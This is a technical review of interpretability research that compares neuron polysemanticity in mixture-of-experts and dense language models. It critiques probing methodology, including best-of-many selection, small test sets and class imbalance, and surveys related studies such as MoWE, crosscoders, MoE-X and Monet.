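The training text might matter most for the LaTeX concepts. OLMoE's data include 46 billion tokens from arXiv and two mathematical collections, where LaTeX is common. Groeneveld and colleagues list scientific papers among the sources of the first OLMo release, but no separate source of this kind. Code points the other way, since it makes up about 13% of the text collection behind OLMo and 2.5% of OLMoE's. Yet OLMoE's neurons also beat those of OLMo-1B on the code concepts, so the mix of text is unlikely to explain the whole lead. (Later OLMo models were trained on a newer collection that shares its arXiv text with OLMoE's, and Herbst and colleagues do not say which release they probed.)

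Muennighoff and colleagues trained a better-controlled pair, a dense model and an MoE, to compare their efficiency. Both trained on 130 billion tokens with the same settings, apart from those specific to MoEs. Probing these two models would remove the differences in training from the active-matched comparison, but it would not separate the effect of capacity from the effect of routing.

### Sparser routing and higher scores

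The other argument for routing is a trend among the MoEs themselves. Herbst and colleagues grouped their scores by active fraction, at 0.06, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.25, and report that neurons become cleaner as the fraction falls. Mixtral, which has the largest fraction, beat its dense counterparts but scored noticeably lower than sparser models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper's list of models yields these four groups if shared experts count as active:

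| Model | Active fraction | Experts per layer | Neurons per expert | Neurons per MoE layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.063 | 128 | 768 | 98,304 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.077 | 65 | 1,536 | 99,840 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 0.121 | 66 | 1,536 | 101,376 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 64 | 1,024 | 65,536 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.125 | 32 | 2,880 | 92,160 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 8 | 14,336 | 114,688 |

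The number of neurons per layer doesn't explain this trend. Mixtral has more neurons per layer than any other model in the table, yet its scores are low for an MoE. If only the number of neurons mattered, Mixtral should score at least as well as Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is stronger evidence for routing than the OLMo control, because neurons per layer differ by less than a factor of two across the six models, while the active fraction differs by a factor of four.

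But the trend consists of four points, and three of them are single models from different developers. Expert width also changes along with the active fraction. A single Mixtral expert has 14,336 neurons, more than an entire layer of OLMo-7B, while an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768. The search for the best expert also has more candidates in a model with many small experts. Herbst and colleagues ran only Mixtral with its weights rounded to 8 bits, and it may have been trained in an unusual way.

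Muennighoff and colleagues mention reports that Mixtral began as a dense model. In this method, called sparse upcycling, developers copy each dense feed-forward layer once per expert, add a router and continue training, which gradually makes the copies different. If Mixtral began this way, the 114,688 neurons in each of its layers started as eight copies of the same 14,336. Some may still be near-duplicates, which would leave the model with less usable capacity than expected from its neuron count. Its low scores would then be easier to explain without its active fraction.

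In the same study, Muennighoff and colleagues separated expert width from the active fraction by training MoEs with 8, 32 and 64 experts per layer, of which one, four and eight were active, respectively. The experts had 8,192, 2,048 and 1,024 neurons, so every model had 65,536 neurons per layer and an active fraction of 0.125. After about 130 billion tokens, the model with 32 experts did around 10% better than the one with eight on HellaSwag and MMLU, and going to 64 added another 1–2%. Expert width therefore affects performance even when the active fraction and the number of neurons are fixed. If it also affects polysemanticity, some of the difference between Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B may come from Qwen3's many small experts rather than from the smaller share of them it runs.

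Herbst and colleagues also say that the gap between MoEs and dense models widens as routing becomes sparser. The wider gap could again be a capacity effect, caused by the MoE's larger number of neurons. When an MoE and a dense model have the same number of active neurons, the MoE has 1/(active fraction) times as many neurons in total, so its surplus grows as routing becomes sparser. The actual pairs follow this rule only roughly. Per layer, Mixtral has 5.6 times as many neurons as Pythia-12B, OLMoE has eight times as many as OLMo-1B, Qwen3-30B-A3B has ten times as many as Qwen3-4B, and GLM-4.7-Flash has twelve times as many as Llama-3.2-3B.

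The study reports a similar trend for whole experts. A language model wrote a description of each expert, and another used the description to predict which text the expert was active on. The descriptions worked best for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sparsest of the three models tested. But the other two, OLMoE and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, have almost the same active fraction, so the study compares little more than two levels of sparsity.

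### Probes for user preferences

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, applied the same kind of probe to different concepts. They adapted OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral to follow the preferences of user groups, such as formal language or explanations aimed at experts. They then probed for 20 such preferences, five each for style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness.

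The positive examples for a preference, such as formal language, were tokens from responses written to satisfy it. The negative examples were tokens from responses written for another preference of the same type, such as casual language. The score was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on positive examples and the accuracy on negative examples. Guessing gives 50%. The labels are noisy, as Islam and colleagues acknowledge, because formality is a property of a whole response, and many tokens in a formal response would be the same in a casual one.

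The MoEs scored higher than dense models of similar active size. The lead was larger in the two pairs from the same family, OLMoE with OLMo-2-1B and Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen2.5-3B, than for Mixtral, which was compared with Llama-2-13B. These results extend the finding of Herbst and colleagues from grammar and formatting to more abstract concepts. They don't separate the effect of routing from that of added neurons, because the dense models again match the MoEs only in active parameters. Islam and colleagues also had dense models closer to the MoEs in total size, including OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, but used them to compare response quality and left them out of the published probe comparison.

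How the models were adapted may have contributed to the MoEs' lead. Islam and colleagues first trained only the MoEs' routers on the preference data, then only the experts that the new routers selected most often. In the dense models, they adapted the feed-forward layers as a whole. The MoEs' training therefore concentrated the new behaviour in a few experts, which might make it easier to find in single neurons. The researchers also note that the models differ in training data and recipes, so they can't fully separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

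Their second test produced an exception. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, here the model before and after personalisation. Each of its learned features, called latents, has one direction for each model, and Islam and colleagues selected the few latents that contributed almost entirely to the personalised one. For each of these, they calculated how much its contribution had to be scaled to fit each model's activations best, and took the ratio

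ν = β_original / β_personalised

If the best scale is 0.1 for the original model and 1 for the personalised one, ν is 0.1, and the latent describes something that personalisation added. A ν near 1 would mean the original model already used the latent about as much.

OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B had lower ratios than the dense models of the same family, so the MoEs kept the new features more separate from the old ones. Mixtral's ratios were higher than Llama-2-13B's, so Islam and colleagues restrict this conclusion to comparisons within a family. Mixtral still did better than Llama-2-13B in the probes. The two results don't contradict each other, because ν measures how specific a feature is to the personalised model, not how many features share a neuron.

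Mixtral runs the largest share of its experts, so the exception would fit the idea that sparser routing gives cleaner features. But Mixtral was also the only one paired with a model from a different family, and the crosscoder explained only 65% of the variance in its activations, compared with 74% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 80% for OLMoE. Any of these differences could have caused the exception.

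## Scoring differences that can look like a routing effect

Probing the missing wide dense model would not settle the question if the scoring favoured MoEs. Herbst and colleagues try far more probes on an MoE than on a dense model, and they test each MoE probe on fewer tokens, which the router selects. Any of these differences could raise an MoE's score even if its neurons were no less polysemantic than those of a dense model of the same size.

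### The best of many probes

The study keeps the best result from any layer or expert, so it makes 32 attempts at each concept for OLMo-7B, one per layer, and 1,024 for OLMoE, one per expert. The number of attempts also increases across the models in which sparser routing seemed to go with cleaner neurons, from 256 in Mixtral to 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

More attempts help partly because the procedure can miss the best neuron. When k = 1, it tests only the neuron in each layer or expert with the largest gap in average activation between the two classes. This neuron can be a poor classifier if its activations vary a lot within each class. Suppose neuron A has a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 in each class, while neuron B has a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the activations follow normal distributions, the best threshold on A classifies about 60% of a balanced set correctly,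 and the best threshold on B classifies over 99% correctly.

In a dense layer that contains both A and B, the ranking picks A, and B is not tested. If the same layer is divided into 64 groups and the top-ranked neuron in each group is tested, A and B will probably be in different groups, so B may be tested too. The best score could then rise from 0.60 to 0.99 although no neuron has changed. An MoE could therefore outscore even a wide dense control with the same number of neurons, just because its neurons are grouped.

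This advantage should shrink as k grows, because a dense probe that uses 64 neurons is more likely to include B. The ranking could therefore partly explain why the MoEs' lead in the study was largest at k = 1.

### Luck in small test sets

More attempts also raise the chance of a lucky result, especially when the test sets are small. A dense layer's test set has 1,250 tokens, a quarter of the 5,000. The average expert in OLMoE receives an eighth of the tokens, so its test set has about 156.

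Suppose that every probe is useless and guesses at random on balanced classes, independently of the others. The best of N probes, each tested on n tokens, then has an expected accuracy of about

0.5 + z × 0.5/√n

where z is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 2.07 for 32 draws and 3.25 for 1,024.

| Model | Probes per concept | Average test tokens per probe | Expected best accuracy by chance |
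|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 32 | 1,250 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 312 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 768 | 156 | 0.63 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 156 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 | 0.71 |

Even with probes no better than chance, OLMoE would score higher than OLMo-7B, and the sparsest MoE would score higher than Mixtral. Small test sets contribute more to this than the number of probes does. The best of 32 such probes, each tested on 156 tokens, would score about 0.58, while the best of 1,024, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would score about 0.55.

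Luck can also raise the best score when the probes are good. If every probe had a true accuracy of 0.90, the best would score about 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.92 in OLMo-7B. If only 100 of OLMoE's experts were that good and the rest were much worse, the best would still score about 0.95. The study's averages are similarly high, so differences of a few hundredths matter.

These calculations show the direction of the bias but not its size in the study. Real probes are not independent, because experts share many of the same tokens and a mislabelled token counts against all of them, so 1,024 probes behave like a smaller number of independent ones. The study also scored F1 rather than accuracy. However, Herbst and colleagues counted the experts in each layer that came within 95% of the layer's best F1 score and found dozens for some concepts. With so many near-ties, luck can easily decide which expert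 scores highest.

Uneven routing makes the problem worse. An expert that receives only 40 of the 5,000 tokens has ten for testing, and a probe that guesses at random gets all ten right once in 1,024 attempts. Herbst and colleagues recognise this risk in another part of their study, which measures how far the tokens an expert receives differ from the layer's average. They simulate an expert that draws the same number of tokens at random and subtract its expected score. They don't describe a similar correction for the probes. The 95% confidence intervals around their average F1 scores don't account for the bias either, because they reflect variation between concepts, and the bias pushes every concept's score in the same direction.

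### Class balance after filtering

The original 5,000 tokens are half positive and half negative, but the tokens that reach an expert need not be. Suppose an expert receives 45% of the LaTeX superscripts and 5% of the other tokens. It gets 1,125 positive and 125 negative examples, so 90% of its tokens are positive. A probe that always says yes then has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.9. In general, if a share p of the tokens is positive, such a probe scores

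F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

which is 0.67 for p = 0.5, 0.82 for p = 0.7 and 0.95 for p = 0.9. The expert in the example can therefore score 0.95 with a neuron that carries no information about superscripts.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that a classifier with no information maximises expected F1 by labelling every example positive. An ordinary logistic regression isn't trained to maximise F1, and with an uninformative neuron it predicts the more common class. It labels every token positive if most are positive, and every token negative, for an F1 of zero, if most are negative. Choosing the expert with the highest F1 therefore favours experts that receive mostly positive examples.

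Some experts in toy models receive a disproportionate share of the inputs that contain their features. In the models that Chaudhari and colleagues trained from ordinary random weights, an expert with one monosemantic feature received about 10% of all inputs but 18% of those that contained the feature. On a balanced set of examples, about 65% of the inputs that reached it would contain the feature, and a probe that always predicted its presence would score 0.79. The 13 experts with three monosemantic features received about 8% of all inputs but 40% of those that contained their features, which would raise the score to 0.91.

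In OLMoE, the imbalance appears milder by the measure of routing described above, which runs from 0, for an expert whose tokens match the layer's average, to 1. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets scores at most 0.065, and one that handles parts of Asian and African names reaches 0.19, among the highest scores in the model. But this measure barely reflects imbalances in rare concepts. If superscripts make up one in 1,000 of a layer's tokens and nine in 1,000 of an expert's, the difference would add only about 0.003 to the expert's score, yet on a balanced set, 90% of the tokens that reach this expert would be superscripts.

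The filter also changes which negative examples remain. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a probe for politicians can't tell a neuron for politicians from a neuron for people in general if the negative examples are random tokens. An expert that receives only LaTeX has to distinguish superscripts from subscripts, which is harder than distinguishing superscripts from German prose, and this would lower the MoE's score. The task would be easier for an expert that receives superscripts and prose but no subscripts, and the search for the best expert would tend to select such an expert.

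### Fairer comparisons

The paper mentions no rebalancing after the filter, no minimum number of tokens per expert, and no separate data for choosing the best layer or expert. The released code may include steps that the paper leaves out. If it doesn't, Herbst and colleagues could rerun the probes with a different procedure without training new language models.

Choosing a probe on separate data would prevent lucky selection from inflating its score. With useless probes, the expected accuracy of the chosen one would return to 0.5 in every row of the table above. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of probe on 113 datasets, choosing the best kind for each dataset on validation data and reporting its score on test data. They warn that choosing from a large set of probes by test score could have made sparse autoencoders look better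 than they were.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured AUC instead of F1. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so a useless probe averages 0.5 whatever the class balance. Gurnee and colleagues used F1 but checked it against the Matthews correlation coefficient, a more balanced measure, and got largely the same results. Their models were dense, though, so no router changed the class balance from one probe to the next. Neither AUC nor the Matthews coefficient solves the problem of small test sets, so a minimum test set size is also needed. All the datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues had at least 100 test examples, more than the average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would have here.

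Even with separate data, a larger search can find a better probe. Suppose the true scores of layers and experts both vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 1,024 experts would then have a true score of about 0.96, and the best of 32 layers about 0.90. The difference between these two is real, but it doesn't mean that a typical expert has cleaner neurons than a typical layer. The comparison therefore requires the same number of candidates from each model.

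One way to arrange this is to divide the dense layers into pseudo-experts. A wide dense control for OLMoE has 65,536 neurons per layer, which make 64 groups of 1,024. Each group would be scored only on the tokens that OLMoE's router sends to one expert. Both models would have to split text into the same tokens. The dense model and the MoE would then have the same number of candidates, the same test sets and the same class balance. OLMo-7B could supply 320 such groups, ten from each layer, to compare with 320 experts drawn at random from OLMoE. If the MoE still scored higher, that would suggest that its neurons themselves differ, because both models would have been scored on tokens selected by the router.

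Another option is to score every expert on all 5,000 tokens and set its neurons to zero wherever the router didn't select it. This measures the masked activations, so the filter counts as part of the routing effect. It also removes the differences in test-set size and class balance. But the score can then depend more on the router than on the neuron. In the earlier example, a neuron that outputs the same positive number on every token it receives would score 0.60, because being selected at all is a clue. A neuron that detected superscripts perfectly would score only 0.62, because the expert never receives 55% of them. A low score would therefore not show that the neuron is polysemantic. (Scores computed on a layer's output also avoid the filter, but they don't measure individual neurons.)

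### Control tasks

A control task measures how well the same procedure does when there is nothing to find. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. When predicting parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe and a small neural network were almost equally accurate, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the control they reached 71.2% and 92.8%, so the linear probe was far more selective.

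The control can also reverse a comparison between representations. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes each word's identity easier to read.

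A one-neuron probe can hardly memorise anything, so the more useful control for MoEs would test the search for the best expert. It would shuffle the labels among the tokens each expert receives, which keeps that expert's class balance and sample size, and then repeat the whole procedure, including choosing the best expert. Shuffling all 5,000 labels before the filter would work less well because most experts would then have roughly balanced classes, so the control would miss the advantage that imbalance gives.

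*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat it, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for another. In an MoE, the equivalent control would shuffle labels within each expert instead of within each position.

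A probe can score well on a control based on words by learning each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gave each distinct word a random part of speech, and its probe still reached 74.48%. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't be encoded in a model's representations, since a probe can look up a word's label if the model represents the word's identity. Shuffling the labels token by token prevents this because the same word can get different labels. However, only a control based on words can show whether a neuron responds to a word instead of its meaning, a confusion that affects dense models too.

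Subtracting the control score can mislead when scores are close to 1. Suppose an expert scores 0.97 on the real labels and 0.80 on the shuffled ones, while a dense layer scores 0.90 and 0.67. The dense layer has the larger difference, 0.23 against 0.17. But the expert's difference is 85% of the gap between its control score and a perfect score, compared with 70% for the dense layer. Publishing both scores for each model would let readers make either comparison.

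## Small language models trained for the comparison

Researchers can train small models themselves to avoid the differences in data and training between released models. One such study found an MoE less readable than a dense model and another found an MoE more readable, but the studies looked at different parts of the network. None of these studies compared a standard MoE's neurons with those of a wide dense control.

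### Output coordinates at equal compute

The less readable MoE comes from *Mixture of Wide Experts*, in which Mankash and colleagues trained their own design, MoWE, alongside a dense model and a standard MoE. All three models have 19 layers and a residual width of 768, and were trained on 10 billion tokens, half scientific documents and half source code. In each layer, both routed models have 768 experts of eight neurons and run 38 experts per token. A standard expert can write to all 768 coordinates of the residual stream, while a MoWE expert writes to only one.

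| Model | Total parameters | Operations per token | Neurons per layer | Neurons run per token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 133.2 million | 455 | 455 | 2.452 |
| Standard MoE | 363.7 million | 137.8 million | 6,144 | 304 | 2.220 |
| MoWE | 274.2 million | 133.4 million | 6,144 | 304 | 2.417 |

The three models use nearly the same compute, but the dense model runs 50% more neurons than the others. With experts this small, the router uses a lot of compute. Scoring 768 experts takes as many operations (one multiplication and one addition each) as running 256 dense neurons. Comparing the dense model with the standard MoE therefore changes the total number of neurons, the number of active neurons and the routing at once.

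The researchers scored the vector that each feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, one coordinate at a time. For each of 1,024 text sequences, they kept the token on which the coordinate was largest, then ranked the sequences by that value. A language model read the top 20 passages and described what the coordinate seemed to respond to. It then rated, from 0 to 10, how well this description fit the next 20 passages. The average rating divided by ten is r. Because a vague description could fit almost anything, the researchers also had the model rate the same passages against a description written for another coordinate in the same layer, which gives q. The score, which they call specificity, is

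specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

A coordinate scores 0 if its own description fits no better than another coordinate's, and 1 if it fits perfectly. The results are averages over 1,900 coordinates per model, 100 from each layer.

| Model | Own description (r) | Borrowed description (q) | Specificity | Specificity after a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
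| Standard MoE | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| MoWE | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

The standard MoE has a router, three and a half times as many parameters as the dense model and a much lower loss, yet its coordinates score worse. The gap is 0.107, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.031 to 0.184. (The interval reflects variation between layers and coordinates. It can't reflect variation between training runs, because the researchers scored only one model of each kind.)

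The MoE's own descriptions fit better than the dense model's, but it scores lower because descriptions borrowed from other coordinates fit almost as well. About 56% of the passages that most activate the MoE's coordinates are code, so a description like "source code" would suit many of those coordinates. A coordinate can therefore get a low score because it responds to the same thing as other coordinates, even if it isn't polysemantic.

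An earlier, smaller run gave the same ranking for a different reason. Its models had 10 layers and a width of 512, and they trained only on scientific text. The MoE scored 0.193 and the dense model 0.388, but the MoE's own descriptions fit poorly (0.262 against 0.427), and borrowed descriptions fit poorly in both models. This looks more like ordinary polysemanticity, though the evidence comes from 100 coordinates in a single layer.

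### Why neurons and coordinates can disagree

Herbst and colleagues found cleaner neurons in MoEs, but they probed hidden units inside the experts. An output coordinate comes one step later, after the down matrix has mixed those units together:

y_c = Σⱼ W_cj hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the activation of neuron j, including the gate weight in an MoE, and W_cj is how strongly neuron j writes to coordinate c. Suppose one neuron responds only to LaTeX superscripts and adds (1, 1) to two coordinates, while another responds only to German articles and adds (1, −1) to the same two. Both neurons are monosemantic, but each coordinate responds to both superscripts and German articles.

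Extra neurons can make this mixing worse. The standard MoE has 6,144 neurons per layer and 768 residual stream coordinates, so even if each neuron wrote to only one coordinate, each coordinate would receive output from eight neurons on average. The dense layer has 455 neurons, fewer than its coordinates, so each neuron could in principle have its own coordinate. Adding neurons without widening the residual stream could therefore make the neurons less polysemantic but the coordinates more polysemantic.

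The random rotation supports treating the two as different objects of study. If a layer's coordinates had special meaning, replacing them with arbitrary directions should lower the score. The rotation made no difference in the dense model, and the change in the standard MoE was well within the margin of error. This agrees with the earlier point that the residual stream's coordinates have no special role, so the figures of 0.375 and 0.268 are, in effect, for arbitrary directions in two models. The original coordinates did clearly better than rotated ones only in MoWE.

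A model's output can also contain clean features even when its coordinates score low. When Mankash and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the dense model's outputs, the learned features scored 0.489, well above the coordinates' score. They didn't train any on the standard MoE, so it is unknown whether its outputs contain equally clean features.

### What the standard MoE controls for

The standard MoE is the control for MoWE. The two have the same number of experts, neurons and active neurons, so neither routing nor extra neurons can explain why the standard MoE scores 0.268 and MoWE scores 0.523. The most likely explanation is that MoWE's experts write to separate coordinates. The router may still affect MoWE's score, because each coordinate is zero whenever the router skips its expert, which happens on about 95% of tokens if the load is even. A version of MoWE that ran all its experts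 on every token would show how much of the 0.523 depends on the router.

The comparison lacks a wide dense control, which would have 6,144 neurons per layer. By the paper's accounting, this model would have about 353 million parameters and use nearly three times as much compute per token as the MoE.

Mankash and colleagues came close to making this comparison in a 10-layer pilot, where they trained a dense model with as many parameters as the pilot's MoWE. The dense model has 4,355 neurons per layer, compared with the MoWE's 6,144, because a MoWE neuron writes to only one coordinate and needs about two thirds as many parameters as a dense neuron. They also stopped training the dense model after half as many tokens. They reported only its loss, as Wael did for a similar model.

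### A task with known causes

The true features of ordinary text are unknown, so the same study also used artificial data. Each example starts from one of 32 hidden causes, and each cause tends to switch on certain bits in a 256-bit observation and others in a 128-bit target. The model receives the observation and must predict the target, which requires inferring the cause. The residual stream has 128 coordinates. The routed models have 32 experts of eight neurons each and run four of them, so 32 neurons are active, as many as the dense model has in total.

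The researchers measured how strongly each coordinate correlates with each of the 32 causes, then divided each of the coordinate's correlations by their sum. They call the largest share the coordinate's purity. A coordinate that correlates with only one cause has a purity of 1, and one that correlates equally with four causes and no others has a purity of 0.25.

MoWE's coordinates had higher purity than those of the dense model and the standard MoE. All three models predicted about 97.8% of the target bits correctly, so MoWE didn't gain its purity by representing less, as the MoEs in the toy autoencoders may have done. The choice of experts carried about as much information about the cause in the standard MoE (2.97 nats) as in MoWE (3.01 nats), out of a possible 3.47. The standard MoE's router had therefore learned to distinguish the causes, but its experts' outputs mixed them again.

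With 128 coordinates for 32 causes, the standard MoE could have given each cause its own coordinate, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain this mixing. This is the kind of polysemanticity illustrated by the two-neuron layer, where features don't line up with the coordinates. The task again has no wide dense control, although training one would take little compute. A dense model with 256 neurons per layer would have about 312,000 parameters, fewer than the MoE's 345,500.

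### Counting features with a crosscoder

A third option is to measure polysemanticity in a learned dictionary. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a dense model and an MoE, each with five layers, on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. The two models have equal active parameters, so any difference between them combines the effects of capacity and routing.

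They then trained a crosscoder on the outputs of the third layer and used the lengths of each feature's two vectors, one for each model, to place the feature on a scale from 0 to 1:

Δ = ½ × [(‖W_dense‖ − ‖W_MoE‖) / max(‖W_dense‖, ‖W_MoE‖) + 1]

A feature with equal lengths in both models gets 0.5. Chaudhari and colleagues counted features below 0.3 as belonging only to the MoE and those above 0.7 as belonging only to the dense model. This gave 910 MoE-only features, 3,226 dense-only features and 18,940 shared ones. They conclude that the MoE learns fewer but more specialised features.

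These counts don't measure polysemanticity, because they don't record which neurons produce a feature. Suppose two models represent the same 1,000 features, one with a dedicated neuron for each and the other with four features on every neuron. A perfect crosscoder would label all 1,000 as shared, even though the second model is more polysemantic.

The labels are also loose. A feature whose vector has length 1 in the dense model counts as dense-only once its length in the MoE falls below 0.6, so the MoE may still use it a good deal. If the MoE's activations were smaller overall, its vectors would tend to be shorter and more features would count as dense-only. The paper doesn't describe any rescaling to prevent this.

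It is also uncertain whether the features identified as shared really are. Chaudhari and colleagues forced some of them to have the same vector in both models, but many of the others pointed in unrelated or even opposite directions. This mismatch doesn't show whether a feature is shared, because separately trained models wouldn't be expected to use the same direction for the same feature. It would be more concerning if one model were a fine-tuned copy of the other.

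Even the evidence for specialisation is mixed. The MoE-only features were active on more tokens than the shared ones, and the dense-only features on fewer. A feature that is active on more tokens is usually broader. Chaudhari and colleagues did not examine what the features respond to, and leave that for future work.

### Width, sparsity and routing on chess games

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, examined hidden neurons, varying width, sparsity and routing in turn. They trained eight-layer language models on written records of chess games, with one character per token. Chess is a good test because the exact board position is always known. The features are the 768 combinations of a square and a piece, such as a white knight on f3.

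For their first score, coverage, the researchers found the neuron and activation threshold that best predict each of these features, then averaged the F1 scores. For their second, reconstruction, they used only neurons that predict a feature with at least 95% precision on the training games, and measured how well these neurons together recover the board in new games. Reconstruction is closer to a test for monosemantic neurons, because a neuron that often fires strongly for another reason can't reach 95% precision. For MoEs, they scored the masked activations.

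One experiment increased the neurons per layer in a dense model from 1,024 to 8,192 while keeping the residual width at 512. Coverage rose more efficiently than when the whole model was widened. This directly measures the capacity effect in a language model, for a fixed list of concepts. Part of the rise may again come from choosing the best of more candidates.

They also limited how many neurons could be active in a dense layer, either by keeping only the largest activations or by using ReLU in place of GELU, a smoother function that seldom gives exactly zero. This resembles routing but requires computing every neuron, as does the mask over individual neurons described earlier. Coverage usually improved, especially in larger models, although the sparsest setting wasn't always best. In the main comparison, however, the dense model with ReLU scored below the one with GELU.

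| Model | Neurons per layer | Neurons run per token | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Standard MoE, GELU | 16,384 | 4,096 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE with new router, GELU | 16,384 | 4,096 | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Standard MoE, ReLU | 16,384 | 4,096 | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (new router, ReLU) | 16,384 | 4,096 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

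All the MoEs have eight experts and run two per token. They beat the dense models on both scores at almost the same prediction loss, but they have four times as many neurons, so the lead again combines the effects of routing and added neurons.

The four MoEs in the table have the same number of neurons but differ in their activation function and in how the router chooses experts. The new router selects the experts with the fewest estimated non-zero activations. It treats each expert's weights as random draws from a normal distribution, so every neuron in an expert has the same estimated chance of being positive on the current token, and it picks the experts with the lowest chance. With ReLU experts, this cut the average number of non-zero activations from about 313 to 166, but the scores hardly changed. Switching from GELU to ReLU raised reconstruction by about 0.1 with either router and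 left coverage nearly unchanged. The way experts are chosen therefore matters little in these experiments. Every version has a router, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adding one.

In the width experiment, the dense model with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53, well above any MoE in the table, although the MoEs have twice as many neurons. Taken at face value, this suggests that extra neurons alone would raise coverage by more than the MoEs' whole lead, and that routing lowered coverage.

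But the two sets of scores may not be comparable. If they are, doubling the dense layer from 4,096 to 8,192 neurons raised coverage from 0.356 to 0.53. The paper also gives two different training lengths for the chess models, 60,000 and 600,000 steps, and an appendix lists the same 0.356 in a section whose stated model shape implies only 2,048 neurons. In a separate comparison across sizes, MoE-X did better than dense models with equal active parameters. One more doubling in the width experiment, to 16,384 neurons, would have provided a wide dense control.

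Training history had as large an effect as some of the architectural changes. Yang and colleagues built MoE-X by sparse upcycling from a dense model. An MoE-X trained from scratch scored lower, at 0.398 on coverage and 0.657 on reconstruction. The fairest dense comparison for the upcycled model is a dense model that continued training for the same number of steps, which scored 0.377 and 0.674. Against that baseline, the upcycled model's lead on coverage shrinks from 0.072 to 0.051, and the MoE-X trained from scratch falls slightly behind on reconstruction. Upcycling raised the scores here, which weakens the earlier suggestion that it might explain Mixtral's low probing scores.

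The researchers repeated part of the work on ordinary web text, using 1,000 randomly chosen neurons instead of the best ones. They tested written descriptions of these neurons, much as Herbst and colleagues did for whole experts. The smaller MoE-X did as well as features from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, and the larger one did better. These MoEs weren't matched to the dense models even on active parameters (180 million against 124 million for the small pair), so the test is weak evidence about routing.

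### Many experts without many neurons

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built a model with 262,144 experts per layer, which sounds like an enormous increase in capacity. However, the experts share their weights. In one version of the design, each expert combines one of 512 input matrices Uᵢ with one of 512 output matrices Vⱼ:

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢ x + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Here σ is the activation function, and bᵢ and cⱼ are learned constants. There are 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs, but storing them takes only 512 matrices of each kind. Four times as many experts would need twice as many matrices, so the number of expert parameters grows with the square root of the number of experts.

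In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, each layer has 512 input matrices that feed 16 neurons each, for a total of 8,192 distinct neurons. That is four times the residual width, a common size for a dense layer. If every expert had separate weights, a layer would have 4.2 million neurons and about 17 billion parameters.

Park and colleagues compared Monet with dense models of nearly the same total size, trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 9% more parameters than its dense counterpart and uses 8% more compute, because it calculates all its neurons before applying the router's weights. Judging by the parameter counts, the dense model also seems to have about 8,192 neurons per layer. If so, this pair comes closer to isolating the effect of routing than any of the comparisons above, though Monet also has shared matrices and two extra terms in its training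 loss.

However, they mostly measured experts. They called an expert specialised in a subject if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly for that subject as for any other, then deleted the experts for one subject at a time. Accuracy fell mainly in the chosen subject. In a version trained on code, deleting the Python experts lowered the share of Python problems solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, but the average for five other languages by only 1.1.

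In the dense model, they removed neurons by a similar rule, and the damage spread to other subjects. They take this as a sign of entangled features. But the rule removed about 6% of the dense model's neurons per subject, compared with only 2.2% of Monet's experts. An expert can also be specialised without having monosemantic neurons. In the version above, each neuron serves all 512 experts that use its input matrix.

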